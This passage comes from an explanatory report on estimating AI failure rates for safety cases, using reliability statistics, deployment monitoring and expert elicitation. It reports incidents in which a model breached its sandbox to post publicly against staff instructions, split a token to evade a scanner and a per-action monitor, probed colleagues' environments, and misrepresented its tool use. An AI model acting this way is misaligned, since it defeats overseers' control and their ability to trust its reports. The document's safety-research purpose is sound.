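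Let *p* be the probability of a failure in any one task. If the tasks are independent, the probability that *n* tasks in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large *n*, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 2,000 clean test trajectories give a bound of about 1 failure in 670 tasks, and 50,000 clean live tasks give a bound of about 1 in 17,000. The company needs about 3 million clean tasks to lower the bound to 1 in a million.

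*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains what a 95% confidence bound based on failure-free operation means. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The probability that the true rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand.

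A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need 4.7 million tasks instead of 3 million. This creates a strong temptation to classify the failure as something else, which the company can resist by writing down its definition of failure before it starts counting.

The calculation also assumes that the company would have noticed every failure. Let *r* be the monitor's recall. A task then produces a detected failure with probability rp, and the same steps give a bound of about

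3 / (rn).

If the monitor catches half of the failures, the company needs 6 million tasks without an alert to bound the failure rate at 1 in a million. If it catches one in five, as in the earlier example, 50,000 tasks without an alert give a bound of only about 1 in 3,300.

Recall is itself an estimate. If the company plants ten violations and the monitor finds nine, the 95% lower bound on recall is only about 61%, even if real violations are as easy to find as the planted ones. They may well be harder to find, because engineers can plant only the kinds of violation they have thought of, and an agent that hides its actions gives them no examples to work from.

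Road statistics also undercount failures. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of self-driving cars from the research organisation RAND, gives 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in the United States and estimates the true figure at 382. Official reports therefore include about half of all crashes.

### The classical limits

Kalra and Paddock are best known for working out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse, the cars would have to travel

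ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. This assumes a perfect record. To estimate a fatality rate to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would need to see (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

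Less serious failures take far fewer miles to assess. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same method requires only about 3.9 million injury-free miles. A developer can therefore collect good evidence about injuries long before it has useful evidence about deaths, but it can't assume that a car with a low injury rate will also have a low death rate.

Aviation engineers had found a larger gap between the reliability they required and the reliability they could measure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a target failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of more than a million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

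Another approach is to track how quickly a program improves as engineers fix its bugs, but reaching the target this way can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried tracking improvement using data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as engineers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

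Systems that can be tested much faster than they are used are an exception, which could matter for AI. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough in theory. Flight-control software handles at least ten inputs a second, so its engineers can't save time this way. An AI developer can run thousands of copies of an agent in parallel, much faster than customers would give it work. But somebody has to check each result, and the test tasks have to resemble real ones.

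Littlewood and Strigini put the limit in a form that is easier to remember. If an observer starts with no useful beliefs about a program and sees it run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without failure, but only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an assessor must first observe a billion, or start with very strong beliefs that the system is reliable.

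Fixing bugs brings diminishing returns because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear early and get fixed, leaving the ones that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A fix can also introduce a new bug, so strictly speaking, the record of failure-free operation starts again after every fix.

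### Conservative Bayesian inference

A clean record supports a stronger conclusion when the assessor already has good reason to trust the system, so several researchers have tried to make use of that prior trust without exaggerating it. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could honestly provide one. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks the assessor for only a partial belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. CBI then selects the complete distribution that fits this belief and gives the least favourable conclusion.

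The simplest case can be worked out by hand. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree θ that the coding agent's failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most a larger value, *b*. The least favourable distribution puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *b*. The good possibility is then as bad as the belief permits, while the bad one is as hard as possible to tell apart from it. After *n* clean tasks, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

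C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Let the claim be a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and let ε be 1 in 100,000. The number of clean tasks needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 80% | about 17,300 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

The zero-failure bound would need about 30,000 tasks, although its 95% has a different meaning. Strong prior confidence can therefore save a lot of testing. For self-driving cars, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that it could reduce the required mileage to a feasible amount. But while CBI is conservative about whatever the assessor leaves unspecified, it does not check the belief the assessor states. In the last row of the table, an assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no operational evidence,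 so the case depends entirely on how that 95% was justified.

The basic method also assumes that tasks are independent, that the pattern of use is stable, and that the record of failures is correct. Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes independence by adding a separate probability that a run will fail if the previous run failed. The assessor then has to state how confident they are that failures come in groups.

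Salako and Muhammad examine the effect of missing detail in failure data. A log may show that a car's safety monitor failed four times without showing whether it intervened needlessly or failed to intervene when it should have. They prove bounds for logs with and without this information, and find that even deliberately cautious use of the less detailed log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. For the coding agent, the company should therefore record not only the number of incidents but also the type of each failure, the agent's version and the conditions at the time.

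### Why AI strains these methods

AI systems usually change before anyone can observe enough tasks to establish a low failure rate. If the coding agent performs 100,000 tasks a week, it needs 30 weeks to reach 3 million. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyses ChatGPT conversations from four successive GPT-5 models, all used between August 2025 and March 2026. A company that restarted its count with each model would have had about two months of evidence per model. The autonomous-vehicle templates allow testing to support a reliability claim only for the version tested.

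Salako and Muhammad describe extensions of CBI that let an assessor carry the old model's record over to the new one if the assessor can argue that the change was an improvement. That assumption may be reasonable for a small repair to a car's software. It is much harder to defend for a new language model, which can be better on average and still fail in a way its predecessor never did.

A developer's history of safe releases also provides only limited evidence that its next model will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. If an observer starts with no view about the method, the expected probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models in a row, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next model is not safe. Even this assumes that the next model resembles the previous ten.

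The way people use a model also changes. Customers give an agent harder work once they learn what it can do, and attackers keep trying until something succeeds. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Part of that variation may come from changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer gives a model), but whatever the cause, one month's rate does not reliably predict the next month's.

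Failures also cluster. Suppose the 50,000 tasks come from 200 code repositories, 250 from each, and that whether the agent oversteps depends partly on how a repository is organised. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent observations as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 50,000 tasks are worth about 1,900 independent ones. As a rough guide, the bound from a clean record then rises from 1 in 17,000 to about 1 in 640.

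Running more copies of an agent may not provide much more independent evidence about its failure rate, because the copies share the same weights. An input that makes one of them fail may make all of them fail. The failures of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were not independent, since the agents exchanged messages and faced the same tests. For the same reason, a week without failures among 1,200 such agents would not be 1,200 independent weeks of evidence.

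A gradual release makes better use of limited evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer starts with a small deployment and expands it as the system runs longer without failure. At each stage, the developer claims only that the system will probably run without failure for a limited period. A claim about the next 10,000 tasks is much easier to support than one about the model's lifetime, and if it is wrong, fewer people are exposed.

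### Published monitoring figures

Developers have begun to publish figures from real use. For about five months in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI used a monitor running on GPT-5.4 to review the work of its internal coding agents. AI News reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. None triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

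If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, there was at most about one moderate alert per 20,000 trajectories. This rate is approximate because alerts were counted by conversation and exposure by trajectory. The absence of top-level alerts gives an upper bound of about 1.5 in 10 million, provided that the trajectories were independent and the monitor would have recognised every case. If the monitor detected only 10% of scheming cases, the bound would be ten times higher.

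Nobody has a good estimate of that recall. The monitor did better than OpenAI's employees at flagging problems, but both could have missed the same ones. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, some of the agents could also inspect the documentation and code behind the safeguards. An agent that learned how the monitor worked might be able to avoid it, so recall could be lowest for the behaviour the top level is meant to catch.

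The deployment data also has to come from the kind of use that the safety claim covers. These figures concern agents doing internal coding work, whereas the attack on Hugging Face took place during cybersecurity tests. Even millions of coding trajectories without a failure would have provided little reassurance about how agents would behave in those tests.

OpenAI's July 2026 account of the long-running model it paused gives useful descriptions of failures but no rate. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public proposal on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the proposal. Because earlier models had given up, their failure rate per task would have been a poor guide to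 a model that keeps trying for an hour.

In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that judged one action at a time might have counted thousands of clean actions and missed the failure that a person would have seen by reading the whole trajectory.

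After adding new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried unsuccessfully, and for no good reason, to get into other employees' computing environments. That attempt would count as a failure under the coding agent's definition. The replay also measures recall only on known situations, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in them.

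Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It did not publish the number of tasks, the hours of use or the monitor's recall, so a reviewer can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Assuming the monitor missed nothing, the bound would be about 0.3% if the model had completed 1,000 independent tasks and 0.003% if it had completed 100,000. The account is good evidence that a limited deployment can reveal failures that tests miss, but little evidence of how often the repaired system fails.

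### Predicting rates from replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to predict a new model's failure rate before release, using real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model. They removed everything after a chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and deceiving users about tools. After the release, they applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

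Across 60 comparisons from three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and those tests 54%.

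A correlation of 0.91 can overstate the method's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour may be far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the replay method was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better in 11 of the 20 categories. Of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, it did better in 8. Safety reviewers most need predictions for these categories, but they won't know in advance which they are.

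The worst error underestimated the risk. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking" 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction. A company with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have released the model based on the prediction, and the actual rate would have been more than three times its limit.

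The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the real product. They estimate that if the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They believe they have since fixed the main cause, but they will need a later release to confirm this. They had updated the method after GPT-5.4's release, although they finalized the predictions before looking at the results.

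Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's next step depends on files and services that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could also cause the harm the company wants to predict. The team therefore used another model to imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, examples of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. When the simulator had these resources, a model that tried to pick the real run out of a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. Realistic runs do not necessarily give accurate forecasts, and most of the evidence on forecasting comes from ChatGPT.

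Replay reduces the problem of evaluation awareness. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

Outside assessors rarely have access to a developer's private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough for a rough check on a developer's published rates. An assessor could also use the estimates to form a starting belief for conservative Bayesian inference, as long as that belief allows for an occasional error of a factor of 20 or more.

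### Failures too rare to observe

None of this helps much with very rare catastrophic failures. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, so a replay of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Similarly, if the coding agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, it has an 82% chance of passing 2,000 tests without a failure, yet it would fail about 100 times in a million live tasks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this difference in scale between testing and deployment by using a continuous measure of risk for each query instead of pass or fail. Because the measure grows predictably with the number of queries, researchers can forecast deployment risks from far fewer queries. But the forecast still needs queries that come close to causing the failure.

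A large exposure can also contain very few opportunities for the failure. Suppose the agent could reach the live password in only 40 of its 50,000 tasks. The other 49,960 provide almost no evidence about whether it would use the password. Forty opportunities without misuse give an upper bound of about 7%, so the agent could misuse the password once in every 14 opportunities and still have no misuse on record. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were misleading in a similar way.

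If the company knows which situations are dangerous, it can test them more often than they occur in live use and correct for the difference. The password is within reach in 0.08% of live tasks. If the agent passes 3,000 realistic tests of that situation, the upper bound on misuse is 0.1% per opportunity. Multiplying the two rates gives a bound of less than one misuse of the password per million live tasks, which requires 3,000 tests instead of 3 million tasks. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for their own method. The result assumes that the agent does not recognise the tests and that the password stays equally rare in live use. It also covers only misuse of the password, and the company cannot choose to test for a failure that nobody has thought of.

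## Expert evidence from judgement, forecasts and review

Expert evidence is the recorded judgement of people who know the subject. A company can use it to identify possible failures before testing for them. Lee and colleagues describe it as evidence for cases where empirical evidence is incomplete, and by a count of their table, eighteen studies explicitly use it.

The coding agent's developer relied on judgement when it chose which threats to test. For example, testers left passwords within the agent's reach because somebody had thought of that threat. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) combined standard lists of attackers, targets and methods of cyberattack and got 560 possible scenarios. They modelled only a small set, chosen mainly for historical precedent and plausibility, so an attack that nobody considered plausible would be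 missing from their results.

Somebody also has to judge whether the 2,000 test tasks cover the agent's real work, and how much harm would follow if the agent published the whole customer database, which has never happened. Somebody has to set the threshold too, for example that the company will tolerate at most 10 cases per 100,000 tasks in which the agent gets round its permissions through a build script, a small program that assembles the software. A security engineer can estimate how often the agent will do this, but has no special authority on how much risk the company's customers should bear.

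Expert judgement comes in several forms, which differ mainly in how anyone could discover that the expert was wrong. An engineer who tells a manager that the agent "probably can't" get round its permissions is giving an opinion that nobody can score. In a structured elicitation, an analyst asks several engineers the same precise question, makes each give a range, and combines the answers by a rule chosen beforehand. A forecast is about whether something will happen by a stated date, so anyone can score it later. In a review, an expert judges somebody else's work, such as whether the 2,000 tasks justify the claim.

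### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, is the best-known method of structured elicitation that tests the experts themselves. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the procedure, which researchers have used for volcanic hazards and the melting of ice sheets.

The analyst first defines the quantity precisely enough that everyone who saw the outcome would agree on its value. For example, the quantity could be the number of times version 3.2 of the agent will bypass its permission file through a build script in its next 100,000 tasks. "The risk from build scripts" is too vague.

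Each expert then gives three numbers, judging that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These divide the possible values into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

The experts also answer seed questions, to which the analyst knows the answers and they don't. For the coding agent, these could be about violations by earlier agents in the company's records. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in the next, and so on. Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *s_k* the share of true answers that fell in bin *k*, and *p_k* the share that should have. The analyst calculates

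T = 2N Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k),

which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The calibration score, *C*, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, *I*, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, except that experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score on the seed questions. The combined probability of any outcome is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

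Suppose three security reviewers answer the build-script question and ten seed questions:

| Reviewer | 5%, 50% and 95% values | Chance of more than 10 | Seed answers in the four bins | *C* | *I* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 10 | 5% | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.2 | 71% |
| B | 10, 15, 20 | 95% | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| C | 2, 10, 40 | 50% | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 29% |

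For reviewer A, T = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.5 ln 1.111), or about 1.5, which gives a calibration score of 0.68. Reviewer B's ranges were far too narrow. Six of the ten true answers fell outside them, when only about one should have.

The pooled chance that the agent exceeds the limit is 0.71 × 5% + 0.003 × 95% + 0.29 × 50%, or about 18%. A simple average of the three reviewers' estimates gives 50%. A company willing to accept a 20% chance would therefore approve the agent under Cooke's weights and reject it under equal ones.

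The analyst should report all three ranges and the reasons behind them, because 18% alone doesn't show the disagreement between 5% and 95%. B may be generally overconfident but may also be the only reviewer who has maintained the build system. If B knows of a specific way round the permissions, an engineer can try it, and the result would be more useful than any choice of weights.

### How far to trust the weights

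Ten seed questions may be too few to tell good judges from bad ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Weighting experts equally avoids this problem, but it gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one.

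Cooke and Goossens used 45 studies to compare performance weights with equal weights and with relying on the best expert alone. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that they scored each method by the product of calibration and information, which is also how Cooke's weights are set, and used the same seed questions for both. The comparison may therefore have favoured Cooke's method, and it can't show how well the weights work on new questions.

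Calleo identifies another problem, which could be serious for AI. The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent. If most of them concern AI progress in one year, and progress that year was faster than anybody expected, a well-calibrated expert will miss many of them at once. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the seed questions were related. Calleo estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

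An analyst can partly correct for this by dividing *T* by the ratio of actual to effective questions. If the ten questions in the example were worth only six independent ones, B's weight would rise from 0.3% to about 4% and the pooled chance from 18% to 22%, so the company would reject the agent. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

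### Forecasts of biological risk

Experts have sometimes been badly wrong about AI. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

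*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 already matched them when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested it in April 2025. A developer that had relied on the forecast could have scheduled its safeguards about five years too late.

This error doesn't refute the 1.5%, which was conditional on the capability. If anything, it is a reason to use 1.5% instead of 0.3%. But it will take a long time to learn from experience which figure is closer to the truth, because a decade without such an epidemic is likely under both. The chance is 97% at 0.3% a year and 86% at 1.5% a year.

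The experts' conditional estimates are more useful for comparing safeguards. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if there were also protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. A developer could reasonably conclude that these measures deserve priority without placing much trust in either number.

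Forecasters in another survey made the opposite error and guessed too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a laboratory trial of novices. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with access to language models to complete three core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters did best, with 16%. The groups were small, so the gap between virologists and everyone else could be due to chance.

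Experts underestimated how well models would do on a written test and overestimated how much models would help people do laboratory work. An analyst can't correct both errors by assuming that everything will happen sooner than experts expect.

The forecasters also disagreed widely about the risk of a major outbreak in 2028. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or lower and a quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference that can't be seen from the median of 0.3%. Their estimates moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. This may be partly because they learned from what they saw and partly because they were reluctant to differ from the group.

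### Beliefs about speed

People can also misjudge their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each task. The developers expected the tools to cut their completion time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with the tools.

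For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they had taken 80 minutes with AI, when they had taken about 119. Outside experts were no more accurate, as economists predicted a 39% time saving and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The slowdown result is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a later METR experiment with 57 developers, in which tasks took 18% less time with AI for those who returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect, but the true saving is probably larger, because 30 to 50% of the developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

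The newest result comes from a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which people spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model. Those working with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast.

Beliefs and measurements still differ. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The two figures measure different things, because a company speeds up less than its fastest individual tasks. METR treated the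 polls as very weak evidence.

Forecasters had erred in the other direction. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A safety case that relies on staff impressions ("our engineers catch more faults with AI review") or on a forecaster's doubts needs measurements to support them.

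### Reviewing somebody else's work

METR's estimate for Anthropic also depends on judgement. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside reader can examine only part of METR's reasoning, so a safety case that cited the estimate would rely more on METR's judgement than on its data.

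Some claims are hard to test without expert reviewers, such as a developer's claim that its model can't carry out AI research on its own. A program can check whether code runs faster, but not whether somebody has answered an open research question well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore had the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers grade AI agents' answers to the papers' central questions. The researchers had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on model usage for each question.

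The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and had presented weak negative results as real findings. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results.

These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, which gives their judgement more weight than ordinary peer review. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. But the original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Such a bias would be dangerous in a safety case because it would make the model look less capable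 than it is.

The reviews are still fairly convincing, partly because AI reviewers raised many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The broader claim that current models can't do AI research is weaker. It is based on only two papers, and the agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so they might have done better with a better set-up.

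A developer can test a reviewer by planting errors. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probability estimates, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors would have a 5% chance of catching all three. A reviewer who objects to every estimate would also catch them, so the developer should count objections to the genuine estimates too.

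### Models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models for this kind of judgement because experts are scarce and slow. For example, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings made by its own models.

A model might overrate work by models like itself. But if the same rater used the same standard in both months, this tendency would also have raised February's figure, which was below 1%, so it could hardly explain a rise to 26%. A more plausible problem is that the work changed and the rater overestimates Claude's role in the newer kind of project. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample from each month without seeing the model's ratings.

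A model's estimate of something that never happened is harder to check. In a METR (2026) prototype, a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff working with a coding agent and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The developers in METR's first trial made the same kind of comparison about their own work and got it wrong. Before relying on the model's estimates, an analyst should have it estimate times for tasks that people completed without AI and compare its estimates with the actual times.

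Those tasks would serve as seed questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weighting to groups of language models in this way. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not the best on every measure. They were especially helpful when some models were unreliable. Models can answer thousands of seed questions cheaply, which removes one of the main difficulties with human experts. But the answers may have been in their training data, and models from one developer may make the same mistakes.

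### From benchmark scores to a risk estimate

Researchers have begun to combine expert judgement with test scores to estimate harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop in which experts linked scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to probabilities in a model of cyber risk. Its authors call this a preliminary demonstration. Murray and colleagues, who work at the organisation SaferAI, developed a fuller method with six steps:

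1. **Choose the scenarios**, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. **Break each scenario into quantities**: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. **Estimate these quantities without AI**, using historical rates and case studies.
4. **Pick a benchmark** whose tasks resemble each stage.
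5. **Ask experts how AI changes each quantity.** For about five tasks of increasing difficulty, experts estimate the value if that task were the hardest a model could solve. The analyst then draws a curve through the answers.
6. **Simulate the total.** A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, which produces a distribution of annual damage.

In the fifth step, experts make estimates alone, discuss them and revise them, and the analyst combines the revised figures. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings about the question, but a forceful participant may pull the others towards a mistake.

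Suppose 40 criminal groups each make five attempts a year at an attack with three stages. Without AI, the chances of success at each stage are 50%, 20% and 10%, so 1% of the 200 attempts succeed. At $3 million per success, the expected damage is $6 million a year. If experts judge that a model able to solve a certain malware task would raise the chance of success at the last stage from 10% to 30%, the estimate triples to $18 million.

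The link between a benchmark task and a real attack is the weakest part of the method. Experts have to infer what a criminal group could do with a model from what the model can do in a test, and forecasters of the laboratory trial got a similar inference wrong by a factor of five. Another limitation is that once models solve every task on the benchmark, the curve gives the same estimate for any stronger model.

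*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a similar conversion for biology. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and a study of operational risk also found significant results. This corresponds to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, an average that reflects a small chance of perhaps two million deaths and no deaths in most years. All the forecasts used in the estimate were highly uncertain.

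### Objections to numerical judgement

Experts who trained in the same field, read the same papers and work for the same few organisations are likely to share mistakes. If ten reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average is less reliable than that of two independent reviewers. Shared mistakes also compound when a risk model multiplies probabilities. If three probabilities are each typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about three. If the same optimism affects all three, the product is wrong by a factor of eight. Recruiting people from different fields helps more than adding people from the same one.

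Experts may also have a stake in the answer. The developer usually chooses them, and some may hold its shares, while others may depend on research grants that are easier to win when a risk looks large. Rules on the financial independence of outside reviewers can reduce this problem, but the analyst should also check how the result changes when the estimates of experts with a conflict of interest are left out. For example, if reviewer A worked for the coding agent's developer, the analyst would leave out A's estimate, which would raise the pooled chance of exceeding the limit from 18% to about 50%.

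Another objection is that a figure such as 18% looks like a measurement. A manager may remember the figure but forget that it came from three people and ten seed questions. Ranges and rounding help, but neither makes a guess about an unprecedented disaster reliable.

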